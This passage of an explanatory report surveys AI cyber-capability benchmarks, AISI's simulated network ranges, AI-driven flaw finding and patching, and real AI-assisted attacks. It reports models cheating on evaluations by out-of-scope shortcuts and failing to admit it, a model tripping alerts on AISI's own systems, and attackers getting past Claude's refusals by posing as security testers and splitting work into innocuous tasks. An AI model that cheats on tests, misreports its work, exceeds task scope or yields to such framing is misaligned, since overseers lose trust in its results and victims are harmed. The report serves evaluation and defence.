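They also found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4% of the benchmark. The most common problem, in 205 tasks, was that the repaired version still contained a flaw that fitted the description. An agent could follow the instructions correctly and still fail because it crashed both versions. Errors in the benchmark can lower a score as well as raise it, and the correction to 78.8% removed only the undeserved passes.

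An input that triggers the wrong flaw still shows a real fault in the program. Counting it as a pass is a mistake in a test of reproduction, but the input is hardly evidence that the model lacks offensive skill. Wang and colleagues' agents found 10 previously unknown flaws while trying to reproduce known ones.

CyberGym's larger limitation is that it only tests whether agents can crash a program. Using a crash to take control of a computer requires further work, which may be much harder. The benchmark also focuses on memory errors in C and C++ programs, and in its main version the agent is told what kind of flaw to look for. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) removes some of this help. Its 920 tasks require agents to find a flaw, trigger it and write a fix, in projects with a median of about 613,000 lines of code.

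### Tests on current software

FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, goes further by using current software and devices. Its testers give the model a verifiable security goal, but they don't plant a flaw or prepare a route to the goal. The model may have to discover a zero-day or work out how to exploit a known flaw in a realistic setup.

In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

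| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned the levels by predicted difficulty, but the predictions don't match the results very well. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. The overall improvement is therefore more informative than the change at any one level. The zero at the elite level is still important, because Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

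Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but the testers had switched off a protective layer, so an attack on an ordinary user would need a second flaw. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app to change or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them. Irregular says it is reporting all the flaws to the organisations responsible.

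These discoveries are stronger evidence of offensive skill than a high capture-the-flag score, because the answers could not have been in the model's training data. However, Irregular did the work with OpenAI, and its summary omits uncertainty intervals and the number of challenges at each level.

Astra's progress was uneven. In a separate set of 22 short challenges, its average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from Sol's 85%, but on evasion (avoiding detection) it scored 52% to Sol's 51%. With so few challenges, a modest improvement in evasion could easily have gone unnoticed. But if the result holds, models are getting better at breaking into systems faster than at staying hidden in them, which would favour organisations that monitor their networks closely.

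### Runs that break the rules

Security tests encourage models to look for ways around restrictions, and some models also look for ways to cheat on the test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

All five models in the study tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI regards these rates as lower bounds because it used another language model to search the records of the runs, and that model may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks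 that how developers train a model has a large influence on how often it cheats.

The percentages count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would raise a score. Suppose a model finds the flag in 50 of 100 runs. It breaks the rules in 12 runs, and 5 of these produce a flag. The testers have three options:

| Treatment of the 12 runs | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every flag | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
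| Count the 5 flags as failures | 45 ÷ 100 | 45% |
| Leave all 12 runs out | 45 ÷ 88 | 51% |

Accepting every flag gives the model credit for a skill it may not have used. Counting the five as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved those tasks without cheating. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, leaving the runs out will make the remaining sample contain too many easy tasks.

AISI says it manually reviews the records behind its published capability results and that, as far as it knows, cheating has not inflated them. Results from testers who don't check deserve more caution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also found cheating and built a tool to search its old test records for it.

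Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The models in AISI's study did not consistently report their cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable sign of cheating. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated.

Throwing out runs that break the rules can hide evidence useful for risk assessment, since a criminal has no reason to stay within a task's scope. AISI once misconfigured a task so that it had no solution. The model kept trying to get around the problem and eventually set off a security alert on the institute's own systems. The run did no damage, but it would count only as a failure in a pass rate.

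## Attacks on whole simulated networks

A model that passes most single tasks may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. In a capture-the-flag task, the testers have chosen the target. An intruder on a company network has to work out which machines matter, attack them in a workable order, and try another route when one fails. A password found on the first machine may only become useful hours later, on the tenth. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether a model can do all of this in one run.

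### How failures add up over a chain

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each, its chance of completing all of them is

0.95³² = 0.19

So a model that almost always succeeds at each step would fail at the whole attack about four times in five. It would succeed far more often if it could try each step a second time.

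| Chance of success per try | All 32 steps, one try each | All 32 steps, up to two tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

When a command fails, it returns an error message, and the agent can usually correct the command or look for another way in. Some mistakes are harder to undo, such as crashing the only server that leads to the next part of the network. On a real network, repeated failures can also alert the owner.

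Real steps also vary in difficulty and aren't independent. If 30 of the steps always succeed and the other two succeed 20% of the time, the average is still 95%, but the chance of completing the attack is only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. When steps require the same skill, the chance of completing the attack is higher than if they were independent, because a model that can steal a password from one Windows machine can probably do it on the next.

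AI models have done better in tests of single tasks than in tests of longer attacks. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that in an April 2025 contest run by the training company Hack The Box, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and matched the 403 human teams on them, but humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges. Models have improved a lot since then, but the gap remains. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and averaged 59% on scenarios that require a full attack, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. Astra's result on the short challenges looks better partly because one success was enough to count a challenge as solved.

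*RangeFactory* (2026) tested whether the difficulty lies in finding the steps of an attack or in carrying them out. Its benchmark has 287 attack chains, each placed in four networks. In the version that gives the most help, the agent gets a map of the network, the services to attack, the known flaw in each one and the passwords it will need. The best of four models still failed on nearly half of these simulated networks. Adding more machines around the same attack chain reduced success only moderately, but the agents spent much more effort exploring irrelevant machines. Each run lasted at most an hour, so agents may have failed some runs only because they ran out of time.

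### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges are small company networks in which experts planted a series of flaws, each leading to the next. The attack begins once the intruder has access to the network. AISI notes that these ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert.

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Because the testers know the steps, they can count how many each run completes, which gives more information than a pass or a fail.

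In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The three complete runs total 96 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. If every step had an independent 95% chance of success and each run ended at the first failure, the average would be about 15 steps. Opus 4.6's average is consistent with that assumption, but also with one or two very hard steps in the middle of the chain.

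AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for these runs, 40 times the 2.5 million it allows on its easier capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. AISI capped two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, at 10 million tokens and gave several others only five runs above that level. Comparisons with older models are therefore more reliable at 10 million tokens than at 100 million.

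Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete the attack, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is only weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI reported that this version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A model's name is not enough to identify what was tested, because a developer can keep training a model without changing its name. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts.

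### How Zero Energy works

Once models could finish undefended ranges, AISI needed harder ones. It spent five months building Zero Energy with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI didn't plant a route to the goal. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which takes this detail from another outlet's summary.

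The company keeps its Windows accounts in three separate systems, for office work, network management and research, so breaking into the office system doesn't automatically give an intruder control of the research system. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the computers looks for and blocks malicious activity.

The model starts on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no username or password for it. It must recover the hash, or scrambled version, of the password for the research system's main administrator account. Windows often accepts the hash in place of the password, so an intruder who has it can act as the administrator. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* reports that a run counted as a success only if the model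 supplied the correct hash, and that AISI gave the models no hints.

This scoring is simple and hard to dispute, but it gives a model that gets most of the way the same score as one that gets nowhere, because without a planned route there is no list of steps to count.

### The result of 1 December 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of its 12 runs, and an infrastructure problem cut the other one short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, didn't solve it in any attempt, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved through 2026.

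The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 at OpenAI's public prices. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so the median is a better guide to the time and money a normal attempt would take.

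Every finished run succeeded, so these are also the costs per success. At Mythos Preview's original success rate on The Last Ones, an attacker would pay for more than three attempts per success, on average.

The models also worked in ways that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined information from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that the work drew on cryptography and the inner workings of network protocols and operating systems. One reason the earlier ranges had not produced this behaviour may be that models could get through them by finding flaws the designers had planted.

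### Conditions of the test

AISI named many differences between the test and a real attack. Most of them made the attack easier, but not all.

| Condition | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Someone using the public versions would also have to get past refusals and monitoring |
| No security team, human or AI, responded to alerts | Nobody could lock the models out during a run of many hours |
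| A router was misconfigured | The models could reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines |
| A group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, was off | Stored passwords and hashes may have been easier to steal |
| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Some attacks might fail on a fully updated network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services | The models had less to search, and didn't face the online login systems that most companies use |
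| There were no real users or old, forgotten systems | The models had nobody to notice them, but also nobody to trick and fewer neglected machines to exploit |
| The internet was off | The models couldn't look anything up or download tools |
| The goal was a single password hash | The models didn't have to find and remove valuable data, or stay in the network afterwards |

The router error mainly affects how the result should be described. The models were meant to break into machines at the edge of the network and work inwards. The error let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach its protected services directly. AISI accepts that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). So the test didn't show that they could get into the network from outside.

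The rest of the result is useful despite the error, because the models had no login details and had to get from those internal services to full control of the research system. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never took full control. The next version of the range will have stronger separation between its parts and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. If the models do much worse from outside, the router error accounted for much of their success.

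### What a dozen runs can show

With so few runs, chance can change a success rate considerably. The interval that worked for the 40 Cybench tasks is unsuitable here. For 12 successes in 12 runs, its standard error is √(1 × 0 ÷ 12), which is zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true success rate that could reasonably have produced the observed result. For a success rate p in n runs, its limits are

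(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval runs from 11% to 60%. With 12 in 12, it runs from 76% to 100%.

| Range | Model | Reported | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
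| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance. The newer version of Mythos Preview is probably still better, and the stronger evidence for that is its completion of Cooling Tower, which the earlier version couldn't finish.

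The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the upper end of its interval would be 56%, below the lower end of both Astra intervals. But 12 successes don't prove near-perfect reliability, because a model that fails one run in five would still complete 12 in a row about 7% of the time.

All these intervals describe repeated runs on the same network. To estimate how often a model could take over networks in general, testers would need many different networks. *RangeFactory's* 287 attack chains partly meet this need, although its networks contain planted flaws.

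### Are the ranges too easy?

The objection that ranges are easier than real networks applies fully to The Last Ones. After the first Mythos Preview result, AISI claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already given it access. The objection applies only partly to Zero Energy, where two models succeeded against protections that many companies lack.

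Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, suggests that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. This is plausible, because real companies have old servers, reused passwords, forgotten accounts and misconfigured routers, and an intruder needs only one way in. But Haigh also warns, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

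The lack of defenders is the most serious remaining weakness. A typical run on Zero Energy lasted 15 hours or more, which would give a security team time to notice strange connections and shut off the affected machines. Irregular's evasion results also suggest that GPT-6 Astra is worse at hiding than at breaking in. According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that detection only helps if defenders react in time. An overnight attack on a company with no night staff might meet little more resistance than the models met in the test.

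### Do the tests understate the models?

The opposite objection is that the tests stop models too early and give them poor tools. There is good evidence for this. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI's 2.5-million-token cap for shorter tasks would have stopped the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy after about 3% of the tokens it used.

Other testers set even tighter limits. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) paired models with the scaffolds their developers recommend, such as OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.5, which should help the models. But it allowed at most 500 steps and two hours for attacks that spread through an internal network. Every successful attempt on Zero Energy would have failed under a two-hour limit, since the fastest took more than five hours.

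On Zero Energy, a better scaffold couldn't raise the Astra models' success rate, because they already solved every run they finished. It might make them faster or cheaper to run, or let them finish a harder range. It could also help GPT-5.6 Sol, whose zero success rate applies only to the set-up tested. Engadget reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

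The two objections don't cancel out, so a good next test would need both a larger budget and active defenders. A larger budget could reveal more skill, but it wouldn't show whether a model can avoid a security team. If a model failed against defenders on a small budget, it would be hard to tell whether the defenders or the budget stopped it. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

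AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a person, since it tested them alone. A criminal could steal or buy a working login, give it to the model and step in when it got stuck. The model would then not need to break in from outside, which is the step the router error let the Astra models skip. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), is addressed to all organisations, including those with networks much weaker than Zero Energy.

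## Defensive skill: finding flaws, fixing them and detecting intruders

To follow the NCSC's advice to fix flaws within hours, defenders have to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write and test a fix, and install it on every affected machine, while watching for intruders who got in first. Models have become very good at finding flaws and useful for the next few steps, though people still do much of that work. It is much less clear how well models detect intruders.

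### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems had to find and repair flaws without human help while attacking each other's software. The winner, Mayhem, was a purpose-built system from ForAllSecure. It combined fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see which crash it, with symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would reach a given part of the code. It did not use a language model. The programs in the contest ran only on a simplified operating system made for the event. Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

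DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source projects. The organisers planted the flaws, so they knew how many there were to find. The table combines the semifinal results from DARPA (2024) with the final results from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

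| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found by chance | 1 | 18 |

Some early reports give lower percentages for the final because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws. The 68% is the share of all 63 planted flaws that teams patched, although DARPA describes it as the share of identified flaws. Teams patched 80% of the flaws they identified. These figures combine the results of seven teams, so a single system would probably have done worse.

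DARPA reports an average of 45 minutes per patch and a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a task could be a patch, an input that proves a flaw exists or an assessment of a bug report, so $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing one flaw. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. This figure probably overstates what a single team would spend per flaw, because all seven teams searched the same code and the money also paid for finding real flaws.

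The teams relied heavily on general-purpose models. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that the third-place team, Theori, mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and spent the least per patched flaw. The two teams ahead of it combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing. DARPA then paid the finalists to try their systems on important open-source software, where they had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

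### Finding flaws in widely used software

Google's Big Sleep was one of the first agents to find serious flaws outside a contest. In autumn 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. According to ITPro, the developers fixed the error the day Google reported it, before it appeared in an official release. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which it said attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Techzine reports that Google's analysts had seen signs of the preparations but couldn't identify the flaw themselves. The flaw was real, but outsiders can't verify Google's account of the attackers' plans.

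Big Sleep had reported only 20 flaws by August 2025, mostly in open-source software (Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*). In 2026, developers began to report that models had found hundreds of flaws.

The best counts of security fixes come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and decides which reports deserve a fix. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 of the April fixes to Mythos Preview's first scan. Outsiders reported another 41. The remaining 111 came in roughly equal parts from further Mythos Preview work, other models, and older techniques such as fuzzing. Mozilla's own work with models accounted for about 345 of the 423, or four in five.

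A month or two earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in one Firefox version. The increase to 271 came partly from the better model and partly from the much better software Mozilla had built around it. The new system ran many agents in parallel, each looking for flaws in a particular file.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, whether or not Mozilla had a working attack. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws. The models repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before, but failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to close it.

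Google has seen a similar increase in its Chrome browser. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Google's AI system found one flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years. Google (2026) lists another 327 security fixes in Chrome 152, which came out in August. Google credits language models for much of the increase but doesn't say how many of the bugs they found. It still relies on fuzzing for flaws that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code.

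Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Within a month or so, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' figures, because the details stay private until users have had time to install the fixes. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to follow because the company publishes a running count.

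### Confirming that a flaw is real

For a long time, the people who maintain open-source projects mostly knew AI-written security reports as a nuisance. A chatbot can produce a long, plausible report in seconds, and a maintainer may need hours to prove it wrong. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, he complains of reports that describe flaws in functions that don't exist. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying people for reporting flaws because it was receiving so many bad reports.

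A few months later, Stenberg (2026) said in *High-Quality Chaos* that the problem had gone away. Almost every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but they were mostly very good. The curl team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024, and many of the rest described ordinary bugs worth fixing. Stenberg informally polled other open-source developers, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Python and the Linux kernel, had noticed the same trend. Developers who disagreed may not have answered.

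Reports improved partly because the agents began to test their own claims. In Mozilla's early experiments, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read code and pointed out flaws, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Newer agents write a test case, run it, and discard the suspected flaw if nothing goes wrong. Google uses a second agent to criticise the first one's findings. It has also automated much of the checking of incoming reports, each of which used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes or more. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month, though it admits that the saving is hard to measure.

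The remaining errors are easiest to see where maintainers publish their verdicts. Mythos Preview's scan of curl produced five findings, and heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that the team spent a few hours checking them. One was a low-severity vulnerability, one an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained. Stenberg (2026) counted 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and 3 things that weren't bugs in another batch of 45 reports from an AI scanner. The other report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the flaw it described.

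Anthropic (2026) reports a far higher confirmation rate. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings in open-source software and confirmed 94.2% of them. But this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). A maintainer who already knows about a bug, or doesn't consider it a security problem, gains little from another report. The curl scan produced only five findings in one heavily tested project, so it can't show how Mythos Preview does in general.

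The models also overrate the severity of flaws. In May, the reviewers agreed that 62.4% of the flaws Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were that serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but he took both figures from Anthropic's public records. Inflated ratings can do harm because maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first.

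### Writing and testing fixes

For Chrome, Google has one agent write several possible fixes and another choose among them, and the two go back and forth as programmers do in a code review. Other agents write tests for the various systems Chrome runs on, which Google says can save weeks of work. A developer then reviews the result. Models now draft fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, but Google's account doesn't include the share that developers accept unchanged.

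The AI Cyber Challenge gives a better idea of where automated fixing fails, because DARPA published the failures too. Teams found 54 planted flaws and did not patch 11 of them. Among the 18 real flaws, teams supplied 11 patches for the 12 in Java code and none for the 6 in C. Success rates on planted flaws were similar for the two languages, so the failure on real C code may be partly chance. It is still a reason for some caution about results from planted flaws.

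Companies can use such tools to fix their own code quickly. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that finds flaws and proposes fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed partly to these companies not having to report the flaws to anyone else and wait for a fix. The count is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many fixes later caused problems.

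Fixing flaws at this rate still takes a lot of people. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others checked reports, tested fixes and managed the releases. Catching a flaw before release takes less work. Google's agents scan every change to Chrome's code, and in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Anthropic's counts for open-source software show how far fixing flaws has fallen behind finding them. Openwall (2026) preserves the numbers of reports and fixes from May, when the public count began.

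| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of fixes by about 3 a day. The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known fix tripled.

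These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the fix. Some reports are recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before the details become public. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so they may include false alarms. It also lowered its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates. Garrity had earlier found 421 fixes listed on the dashboard but only 202 in Anthropic's detailed ledger, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

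Many findings wait even before they reach a maintainer. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Duplicates explain some of the difference, and Anthropic says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed. The delay also wastes work. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed by the time Anthropic reported them.

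Many maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. The high- and critical-severity flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to patch on average. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, and Stenberg describes the month as a great relief. The reports soon resumed. In October, Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the next release would fix 22 flaws, including one of high severity, a rating that curl had given only twice since 2021.

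Sending a fix along with a bug report may help get the bug fixed. The security company Trail of Bits uses AI to find flaws in open-source projects and also writes patches. By its own running count, it has reported 2,036 potential bugs. The projects have accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, which is about twice Anthropic's rate. Another 213 fixes are waiting for approval. The two companies work on different projects and different kinds of bugs, so the patches may not explain the whole difference. Maintainers still have to check that each patch works and doesn't introduce a new flaw.

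### Getting fixes installed

Publishing a fix can briefly put users at greater risk. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a fix, work out the flaw, and attack people who haven't updated yet. The time between a fix appearing in the code and reaching users, which Google calls the patch gap, typically lasted weeks. Google is now trying out two security releases a week to shorten it.

After that, the user has to restart the browser. Google can check a report, write and test a fix, and release it in one or two days, but many people leave Chrome open longer than that because they don't want to interrupt their work. On Macs, Chrome now restarts by itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also working on a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs.

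Chrome is an easy case because one company controls the code and the updates. Stenberg describes a call with a large US power infrastructure company that had found an outdated copy of curl's library, with several known flaws, on a Windows computer. The company asked the curl team to update the file, but the team couldn't. Thousands of Windows programs use the library and many install their own copy, which only whoever built that copy can safely replace. The company first had to find out which program had installed the file. The flaws already had fixes, so a model that wrote better ones would not have helped.

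For the same reason, each of the 629 flaws that Anthropic counts as fixed remains open to attackers on every machine that still runs the old version.

### Detecting and stopping intruders

Attackers can still break into a fully updated network with a stolen password or an unknown flaw, so defenders also need to detect intruders. Most public evidence that models help with this comes from individual cases. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that AI agents at Google's security firm Mandiant found over 100 verified, serious flaws in two days during an investigation into stolen company code. That could help a victim fix its software before the thieves find the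 same flaws.

Success stories like these don't show how many intruders a model misses or how many false alarms it raises. False alarms matter a great deal because nearly all network activity is harmless. Suppose a network records a million events a day, and an intruder causes ten of them. A detector that catches 90% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would produce 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A model could help by investigating the alerts, but only if it rarely dismisses a real one.

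*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., June 2026) reports one of the more direct tests of models as defenders. In each of 20 experiments, one AI agent attacked a simulated network while another defended it. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five well-known hacking groups linked to governments. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a security model from Alias Robotics. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies alias2-mini to governments and other defenders, and one works for the company that provided the networks, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

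The defender got a 30-minute head start to change passwords, tighten firewall rules and check settings. Both agents then worked until about six hours had passed. The defender could read security alerts, block addresses, lock accounts and cut off services. The researchers counted a network as compromised if the attacker gained control of its central account system or spread to at least three machines.

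The attacker compromised the company network in all 10 attempts, taking over 2 to 12 machines each time. On the military network, all 10 attempts ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This held for both defending models and all five imitated groups.

In 8 of the 10 attacks on the company network, the attacker took over Velociraptor, a tool the defender was using to manage the machines, and sent its own commands through it. Nothing in the attacker's instructions suggested this. Security tools often have wide access to a network, so a defender has to protect them at least as carefully as anything else on the network.

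The military results are weaker evidence for AI defence than they look. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an unopposed attacker needed about 4 hours to take over a company network of this kind and about 48 hours to take over a military one. The attacker in the new experiments had only about five and a half hours, so the military network might have held out without a defender. The researchers argue that more time wouldn't have helped, because the attacker had run out of new approaches and was repeating the same scans well before the end. That may be because the defender had closed off the useful routes, but every experiment included a defender, so there is no undefended run to compare with.

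The earlier work did compare networks with and without an AI defender, and found that the defender reduced the attacker's success rate by 0% to 55%. Opus 4.6 is also well behind the best attackers of late 2026, since it never completed The Last Ones. Newer models may be better defenders too.

A defender on a real company network also has to avoid doing damage. Employees and customers use the same accounts and servers as the intruder, and a model that shuts down a payment system over a false alarm could cost the company more than many break-ins would.

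## Real attacks and break-ins involving AI

Results from simulated networks need checking against real attacks. Criminals and spies have used AI models to break into organisations, and models under test have attacked outside systems without being asked to.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

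Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

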